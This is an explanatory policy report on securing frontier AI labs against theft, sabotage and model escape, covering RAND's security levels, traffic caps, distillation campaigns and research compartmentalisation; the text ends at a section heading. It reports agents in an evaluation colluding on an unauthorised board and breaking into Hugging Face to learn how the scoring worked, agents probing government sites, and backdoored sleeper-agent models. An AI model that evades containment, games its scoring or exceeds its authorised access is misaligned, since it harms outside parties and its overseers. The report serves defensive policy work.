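# How a Capable National Government Could Manage Security and Military Involvement During Rapid AI Progress

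## What governments are trying to protect, and from whom

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their strongest competitors are Chinese, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The models write software, find security flaws and help with research, and they now improve within months. Governments have therefore begun to ask how to secure labs against spies and saboteurs, and what part intelligence agencies and armed forces should play in the work. Proposals range from free advice to state ownership.

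Companies ordinarily look after their own security, but AI developers have become targets for foreign states much faster than they have learned to protect themselves. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this point to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026). He described the developers as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business often depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology.

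### The assets

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND (2024), a report by a US research organisation, concentrates on weights because they embody nearly everything a developer has paid for. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. RAND estimates that running a stolen copy of such a model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

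The weights most attractive to thieves may belong to models that nobody outside the company can use. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues this on the grounds that internal models are ahead of the public ones and that some of them help to build the next generation. Lohn gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not put it on general sale, so a foreign government that wants to know what it can do has to steal it. Developers of such models also hold lists of thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities, which are also worth stealing.

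Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if he has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights give him one working model. Some methods require tens of thousands of lines of code, but others are simple enough to learn from an overheard phone call.

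Computing hardware matters because it can be stolen and because it stores the model weights. Lohn testified that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of export-controlled AI chips.

The last asset is integrity, meaning that a model behaves as its developer trained it to. Lohn pointed to research in which 250 planted documents were enough to put a hidden trigger into a model. The Cipher Brief article cites related experiments with "sleeper agent" models, which appear harmless in testing and turn malicious later. A government that buys AI for its armed forces or power grid has reason to care about integrity even if nobody steals anything.

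### Theft, sabotage and escape

A thief copies an asset, so the developer still has its model, may not notice the theft, and cannot take the copy back. Sabotage damages the asset itself, for example by corrupting training data or wrecking a data centre. Escape can happen without any enemy, when a model running as an agent (a system that takes actions on computers by itself) gets past the limits its developer set and acts on outside systems or, in the worst case, copies its own weights to machines the developer does not control.

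Some defences help against all of these threats. Limiting the traffic that leaves a data centre makes it harder for a spy to remove terabytes of weights, for a planted program to send information to whoever planted it, and for an agent to reach the internet. Strict permissions and reliable logs also help against all of them. Other defences address only some threats. Encrypting stored weights does not protect against poisoned training data, and an agent misusing credentials its developer gave it can pass checks that would stop an outside intruder.

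The dangers can also combine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker might poison training data so that a deployed model leaks research secrets when triggered, and that in-house coding assistants might show restricted information to staff who aren't authorized to see it. The scales in both RAND studies measure only protection against theft, so a developer could score well on them and remain badly exposed to sabotage or escape.

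### Five classes of attacker

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Rough scale of one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
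| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | A well-known criminal hacking group; a disgruntled researcher |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | A foreign intelligence agency's standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of a leading state |

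The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. Insiders and criminal syndicates are in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. RAND's scale of defences, SL1 to SL5, matches the classes level by level.

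The upper end of the scale is the least certain. RAND's interviewees agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. The budgets for those two categories can also be misleading, because a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more operation than it spent developing them.

### What the public record contains

Very few thefts of frontier weights are known. By 2024, RAND counted one certain case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have been carried out by a foreign state.

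On the theft of knowledge, the Cipher Brief article mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. It also mentions the 2024 charges against a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. That employee would count as an OC3 insider on RAND's scale.

This thin record is weak evidence that developers are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders go undetected for years. Members of Congress seem no better informed. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another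 hostile party to reach their model weights, and for an account of their defences. Khanna argued that theft by China could suddenly erase the American lead, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger everyone. A Reuters reporter saw the letters (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, French version). The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

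Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has a much longer public record. It copies much of the other model's ability without access to its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over secretly distilling a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. Around the same time, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many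 Chinese ones.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, then made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxies that hide where a request comes from, and software that switches to another route when a developer blocks the first. They judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

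The claim that someone queried these models on a huge scale looks well supported, but it is harder to say how much of China's progress came from those queries. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, and House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House select committee on China, similarly attributes much of China's apparent progress to it. But the accusers have commercial or political interests, and counts of exchanges do not measure how much a model learned from them. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that some experts doubted whether Fable could have been Kimi K3's main source, because the two models came out so close together. China's government has rejected similar charges before. The agencies' dates are also hard to reconcile. They say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5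 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025, partly to train a model released in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

Lohn told the commission it is unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, digital copyright and economic espionage cover distillation. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions on them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

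For years, China had only limited motives to steal AI. Chinese companies, Lohn argued, try to reach the most users with free models that are good enough, while American ones race to build the most capable system at any cost. Beijing blocks American AI services, and when Lohn testified in April it had bought none of the chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. It also has reason to distrust a foreign model that might contain a trigger. Lohn thought China's motives were growing stronger, because the best models had begun to offer a practical advantage in hacking.

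Events since April support him on that last point. The House committees cite an unnamed American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos had five months earlier. That is a competitor's assessment, but the US standards agency NIST also rated the model the most cyber-capable yet released with open weights, which anyone can download. According to the committees, removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. OC1 and OC2 attackers can therefore get such an ability without stealing it, whether it began in a guarded American lab or a Chinese lab developed it independently.

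### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI evaluation of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

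METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its account in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim, as far as METR could tell, was to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

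A government that guards AI companies only against foreign spies would miss break-ins by the companies' own agents. Containing those agents was largely the developer's private business until the Hugging Face breach, which harmed an outside company. OpenAI recognised its part in the breach only after Hugging Face had gone public. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported the same month, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its agents, and Meta and Google have observed similar behaviour in theirs, according to Alper.

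### What a capable government needs

Most proposals for a larger state role assume a capable government, one that can recruit people who understand the technology, keep secrets, act in time and obey its own laws.

The United States has had trouble with several of these. Lohn described CISA, the main civilian cyber-defence agency, as understaffed after layoffs, uncertain of its leadership and interrupted by government shutdowns. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies, so moving a secret into government hands does not by itself make it safe. On timing, the House committees recall that Congress was warned about the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei in 2012 and years later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove its equipment. Lawfulness also affects security. RAND notes that developers will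 find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services routinely run domestic operations, because the state is then another attacker.

The work of securing AI falls mainly to these bodies:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US defence department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It also runs centres that exchange threat information with companies.
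- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure to defend their systems.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST at the Commerce Department, tests frontier models and deals with their developers.
- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the American intelligence agencies.
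- The Pentagon is the US defence department, which the current administration calls the Department of War.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government.

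## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Size makes model weights easier to defend than most secrets. The file for a frontier model runs to terabytes, so nobody can memorise it or pass it on over the telephone. Copying it takes time, and a defender can make it take longer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls weights "uniquely defensible" on these grounds. But a developer cannot simply lock the file away, because to train a model or answer a customer it has to load the weights into chips and decrypt them there. Many engineers, programs and network links have some connection to those chips.

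### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its security levels on 38 methods a thief might use to reach the weights, which it identified with just over 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The methods fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing real credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, exploiting features peculiar to AI, reaching supposedly closed data or networks, entering the premises, tampering with the supply chain, and recruiting or pressuring people. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 attackers but open to states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered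 them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, a cloud provider's physical security |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; managed encryption keys; a log of every sensitive interaction; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, and only through software that resists copying; joint approval for sensitive steps; decoys; two independent layers of security |
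| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading intelligence services (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of leading states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network; mathematical verification of key hardware; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

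Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is designed for attackers who may already have legitimate access or know of a flaw that nobody else has found.

At SL4 the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The main new tool is confidential computing. Encryption protects weights in storage or in transit over a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a sealed area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip can also produce a signed proof of which program it is running (attestation), so whoever holds the decryption key can release it only to an approved program.

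Each added layer of security lowers an attacker's chance of stealing the weights. If the layers are independent and he has an even chance of defeating each one, he gets through two layers one time in four and eight layers one time in 256. Real layers share staff, suppliers and software, so his actual chance is higher. Layers also protect only the routes they cover, so he can bypass them all by stealing a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights.

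### What existing standards miss

Data centre operators already have many security standards to choose from, but most suit ordinary business computing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, compared widely used standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. Ordinary data centres mainly monitor the traffic that goes in and out. In a training cluster, the chips exchange more data than the usual monitoring tools can handle, and the network linking them has no natural point for inspecting it.

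Existing standards also don't adequately cover the protection of checkpoints. During a long training run, the developer saves the model at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work, and each saved file is a portable copy of the model. FAI was equally concerned about the computers that manage a cluster, which update its firmware and assign its work, because an intruder who controls them can spread through the whole installation.

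FAI recommends an overlay, which takes an established catalogue of security controls and adds what AI training needs. IAPS found no security standard specifically for AI data centres and wants governments to develop one in phases, starting from current best practice. Governments could then write the standard into purchasing contracts and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are. IAPS also says timing matters, because building security into a new data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and companies are building at an unprecedented rate. Limits on power and permits will push many new sites outside Western countries, and IAPS considers those sites especially vulnerable.

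### The draft SL5 Standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft overlay for SL5, the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worked on it with security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

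The draft supplements 43 controls in ten families of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. It keeps NIST's wording and adds guidance and settings for AI. It deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Unlike RAND's scale, it also aims to protect models from tampering and disruption.

The design puts one closed network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet, though it may link several sites over encrypted lines. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the protected models and host all work that requires access to their weights, including training, fine-tuning and research on how the models work internally. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may develop code interactively inside an enclave.

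Much of AI research consists of trying out code, so Thiergart and colleagues propose running that code outside the enclave. In a lab whose models do much of the research, a protected model could plan an experiment inside the enclave and send out only the plan. Less capable models in the outer network would turn the plan into code and run it in a confined environment. A hardware device between the enclave and the outer network would cap outgoing traffic at a rate far too low to carry the weights.

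The buildings would follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for highly sensitive classified material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, normally without windows, surrounded by radio shielding. People enter through interlocking doors, carry no wireless devices and never work alone. The enclave's computer racks need their own shielding, strong enough to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

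Each AI accelerator (the specialised chip that trains and runs models) also has to be protected from its host computer. It keeps its own identity and keys, blocks the host's access to sensitive memory, encrypts what it sends to other chips and runs only signed code. The developer tests a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, inspects critical parts for tampering, and requires the same care from its suppliers' suppliers. It also sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity and requires two authorised people for any critical operation on the weights.

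### Limiting what can leave the building

The cap on outgoing traffic limits what even an undetected intruder can steal. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, however he got in (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026).

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy that out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. At the slower rate, the developer has three months to notice the theft and may have a better model by the time the copy is complete.

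A thief can steal the weights faster by compressing them first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss, partly because a thief can tolerate inconvenient decompression. At those rates, the 93-day transfer would take between about six days and about 22 hours. To restore the full 93 days against hundredfold compression, the defender would have to lower the cap to 10 kilobits a second. Larger models help the defender, since 10 terabytes take ten times as long to transfer as one.

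A model that serves the public needs far more outgoing capacity. A service that sends text to a million people at once, at 50 tokens a second each and about 32 bits a token, needs 1.6 gigabits a second. A terabyte of model weights could leave on such a line in under an hour and a half. A thief who used the whole line would cut off the customers and reveal the theft. Using only 1% of it, the thief would need about six days to send the uncompressed weights, or about nine hours after 16-fold compression.

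Compression can help the defender too. Text compresses very well, so a data centre that compresses its answers can serve the same customers under a tighter cap. For the most capable models, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the full reply and the strong model only answers its narrow questions. The gain depends on text being easier to compress than weights, and the results on aggressive compression suggest this advantage may be smaller than it looks.

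Other measures can support the cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a server match an incoming request, so that a program inside cannot start a transfer by itself. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* favours a hidden watermark in the weights, which is cheap and would help investigators trace a stolen copy but wouldn't prevent the theft.

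RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Judging by the arithmetic, each camp could be right about a different kind of model. A tight cap is practical for a model that sends short plans to a developer's own staff, but much less so for one with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues likewise say that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They have not yet proposed a specific size for the cap.

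### Where developers stand

Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force grades individual companies. They and others offer a mix of promises, partial measures and general judgements.

In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that AI companies and other organisations had already adopted many of its security measures, especially those at the lower security levels. The companies' promises in 2025 were modest. Nevo pointed out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover insiders or criminal syndicates. Nevo also wrote that OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measures, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Companies can do more than they promise, and policies from 2025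 may no longer apply.

Some evidence suggests that stronger measures are in use. In November 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reported that Anthropic limits outgoing traffic. RAND's scale places hardware limits on output at SL4, but a company with such limits must also meet every requirement of SL1 to SL3 to reach that level.

Confidential computing is further from routine use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called for extending it to AI accelerators, that Anthropic has published a joint white paper on it, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to deploy it commercially. Most of this work protects models while they answer queries. Training is still largely unprotected, although it involves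 equally sensitive material. Gekker and colleagues also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems.

OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft SL5 Standard, though contributors did not necessarily endorse it. IAPS judges that the data centres now being built are not on course to withstand advanced state attackers, and Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against such attackers. On this evidence, the leading developers are below SL5, but it is unclear how far below. Representative Khanna asked for this information in letters to the companies.

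### Costs, government help and unsolved problems

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown. IAPS reports that data-centre companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, so the industry could afford this. A single company has less reason to pay, because it would bear the whole cost while the public got much of the benefit, and competitors that spent less on security could move ahead.

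It is harder to estimate how much security would slow research, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about it. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests that better interfaces could help by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. Even so, the draft standard would change daily work considerably. To test an idea directly on a protected model, a researcher would have to get the code tested and signed first, and work in a sealed room without a phone. If a critical system failed, RAND's SL5 rules would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to repair it.

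RAND expects a company will need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues identify several things the state can do that private firms can only approximate, and Nevo proposes ways for agencies to fill some of these gaps.

| Measure | What a company can do alone | What the government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Links between sites | Use two commercial encryptors in series, from different makers | NSA-certified encryptors, which only agencies and their contractors can get |
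| Trustworthy chips | Set contract terms, inspect parts, keep lists of approved makers | The Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip supply, and anti-tamper technology that agencies have been reluctant to share |
| Secure rooms | Let its own security chief certify them | Official accreditation |
| Attack testing | Hire commercial teams | Exercises by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using techniques commercial teams cannot reproduce |
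| Staff vetting | Check lawfully available records | Access to classified information or new legal authority |

Training a single model at several sites would remain difficult even with money and official help, because the sites must exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. The draft standard forbids direct network links between enclaves, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. At 1 megabit a second, a terabyte of updates would take the same 93 days as a terabyte of stolen weights. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could manage with one exchange a day by courier. They have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance lines could withstand a state attacker, which might allow them to relax the rule.

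Suitable accelerators are also unavailable. According to the draft, as of March 2026 NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial security designs did not cover physical attacks. Chip designers have to settle these features before manufacture, so a lab that doesn't act until it needs them will face a delay of years. A 2024 research design removes the host's processor from the trusted part of the system, but it is still a long way from large-scale chip production.

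A third difficulty is screening the data that enters an SL5 network. The developer has to hold it in a separate area and check it for planted content that could corrupt a model, but no current method reliably catches what a sophisticated attacker might plant. The draft also notes that a model could itself act as an insider, by sabotaging research or trying to copy itself out, but leaves specific measures against this for a later version. That omission looks more serious since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

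### Nevo's proposal for a federal sprint

Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, wants the federal government to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years. The White House would coordinate the agencies involved. The NSA and CISA would give labs better ways to audit their enormous codebases, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools for rewriting insecure software. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund research on chip security, and the Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware and software come from.

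Nevo proposes a feasibility study for secure buildings, then small pilot sites, and finally full-scale facilities that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories. The pilot sites would run finished models but not do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They could be used to test equipment, serve government customers and, in an emergency, house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Government teams would test strategically important systems by attacking them every quarter, and developers would have to fix critical flaws quickly.

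Nevo's main argument is that the programme would let officials secure a model to SL5 quickly if they had to, which they could not do without years of preparation. They need not decide today which models require it. He argues that this preparation does not by itself slow AI progress, which seems right for research and pilot sites, but delays would come when a lab moved its work into those sites. Moving a model into the emergency shelter may also come too late, because a thief may already have copied one of the checkpoints saved over weeks or months of training in an ordinary data centre.

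The plan would give a lot of work to agencies that are already stretched. CISA, for example, is understaffed and would have to help audit code, screen AI staff and design access controls. But Nevo says each part of the programme would be worth doing on its own, so the government could begin with the parts it can staff, such as chip research and a pilot site.

Support for these ideas comes from a fairly small group of people. Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and the security company Irregular contributed authors to both that paper and RAND's 2024 report. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells testing and auditing services and could profit from their recommendations, and they sent the paper to independent reviewers for that reason. Their agreement with Nevo is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

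### Can any defence stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 would be enough against everyone. Past breaches support the more pessimistic view. RAND's list of breached organisations includes Google, Microsoft, Iran's nuclear programme and the US intelligence agencies. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

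For a model in wide public use, this objection is largely right. The model needs an internet connection and plenty of outgoing bandwidth, which weakens the cap on traffic. A rival can also distil it by training another model on its answers, without access to the weights. SL5 measures would still make theft harder, but they would protect much less of the model's value than one would expect for their cost.

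By contrast, a model that only the developer's own staff and systems use needs no internet connection, and a hardware cap slows thieves no matter which flaw let them in. The network in the draft SL5 Standard has no public component. Many of the models most worth stealing are used only internally.

An imperfect defence can still be useful. Even leading states can mount very few OC5 operations, so a system that defeats OC4 attacks forces a state to use one of them on a single target. Delay also helps, because a copy that takes three months to extract may be out of date by the time the thief has it. However, a model that can help build weapons remains dangerous however old it is.

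A government would therefore do better to require SL5 for a few internal models than for every product. The hardest choice comes when a developer wants to sell one of those models, because opening it to the public means giving up the isolation and much of the traffic limit that protected it.

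## Protecting research knowledge and vetting staff

A cap on outgoing traffic can delay the theft of a terabyte of model weights for months, but it can't protect an idea short enough to send in a text message. Weights can stay on guarded servers because people can use a model without holding the file. Researchers have to understand a training method before they can improve it, so the method ends up in their code, notes, slides, chat messages and memories. Copying a file usually leaves a log entry, but someone can give away an idea in conversation without leaving a record or ever realising it was secret.

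Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, the number of people who need it, its location, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. An idea's value has little to do with its size. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can be explained in a conversation. Some ideas also lose their value within weeks because competitors find them independently, so a lab that tries to protect everything will spend much of its effort on secrets that won't matter for long.

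### How ideas leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, after consulting 20 experts. Ten of them met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, ten contributed in writing, and eight gave individual interviews. As in RAND's study of weights, they rated each attack method for each class of attacker. The researchers then compared those ratings with the strength of the defences and adjusted the security levels where the two did not match.

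The panel included four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence (recruiting or manipulating people to get secrets), but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. Its views on how secrets leak therefore deserve more weight than its views on how secrecy hampers a laboratory's work.

The study lists 44 attack methods in the same nine categories as RAND's earlier work on weights, which supplied 38 of them.

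| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that the lab has not updated |
| Misusing real credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving access |
| Undermining access control | 2 | Stealing a key on which a security protocol depends |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy in a shared document |
| Exploiting AI systems | 5 | Getting restricted code out of a coding assistant |
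| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing a researcher |
| Reaching closed data or networks | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Planting malicious code in an open-source package |

The six new methods matter for insights mainly because people can pass on ideas by describing or showing them. The methods include surveillance from outside or inside a building, approaches to former employees, and elicitation, in which an intelligence officer steers a friendly conversation towards a secret. AI conferences suit elicitation because researchers there expect technical questions from strangers.

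Old espionage techniques are therefore useful again. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved Great Seal containing a listening device that US intelligence did not find until 1952. A bug like that might reveal a training method by picking up a single meeting about a training run, even though it could never have transmitted a frontier model's weights.

The experts ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They also judged that every class of attacker, even the amateurs in OC1, could use exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, former employees, trickery aimed at staff, and compromised software packages. These methods all succeed mainly because of mistakes or weak procedures inside the lab, so the lab should fix those before buying expensive defences against elite spies.

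### The five insight security levels

The insight security levels are structured like the levels for weights. They also assume suitable protection for the weights, though a lab could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas.

| Level | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the open internet; detection of malware and intruders |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information; encrypted devices; exit procedures; security training; protection for whistleblowers |
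| ISL3 | Formal compartments; labelled documents; no personal devices; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks; separate encryption keys for each compartment; soundproof and shielded rooms; approval of travel; review of publications; reporting of personal relationships |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check; work only at approved secure sites; nobody in two top compartments; travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site |

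Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, and they compare ISL3 to what defence contractors do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab operates, and some of their measures take years to prepare. Most experts from the intelligence world thought soundproofing and shielding were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

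The dispute over productivity was unusual because both sides largely agreed that strong security slowed research and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the lost productivity. More technical study won't settle that question for a government, which has to decide which ideas would change the balance between states.

### One discovery at three levels

To illustrate the drawbacks of compartmentalisation, suppose a researcher at a lab with 1,000 technical staff finds that showing a model its training data in a particular order cuts the cost of training by a third. The method takes two sentences to explain and 50 lines of code to apply.

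At ISL2, managers share the discovery only with the people who need it, perhaps the 60 who prepare training runs. The company-wide seminar stops. But the restriction is informal, so a colleague from another team can still ask about it at lunch and may well get an answer.

At ISL3, the discovery gets a meaningless codeword and an access list of, say, 25 named people, who sign a confidentiality agreement for that codeword. The lab's login system enforces the list. Other engineers can still use the method, because software adds the protected code to their training jobs only while the jobs run, but they can't read or debug the code. A team working on data quality must apply for access to learn why its own results have changed. People on the list can also no longer ask friends in other teams for casual review.

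At ISL5, perhaps ten people know the method. They work on it only inside an approved building and can't belong to another top-level compartment, except possibly a closely related one. Moving data to another compartment requires two people and controlled storage media. Remote work, ordinary conference trips and joint papers with a university stop. A safety researcher who wants to check whether the new data order makes the model more deceptive has to join the compartment and give up other top-level work.

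Restricting who knows a method reduces the number of people who could leak it. If each person who knows it has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 1,000 people, about 6% with 60, 2.5% with 25 and 1% with ten. Most of the reduction comes from the first cut, from 1,000 people to 60, which is also the easiest to make. In practice, the risk per person isn't fixed, since a foreign intelligence service that learns who the ten are can concentrate on them.

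The drawback of compartmentalization is that researchers miss connections between results. Ten secret results form 45 possible pairs, and if nobody may know more than one result, nobody can notice that two of them work well together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the ISL5 rule is particularly hard on AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. A lab can put closely related results into one compartment, but each person with access then becomes more valuable to a spy.

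### What a security clearance checks

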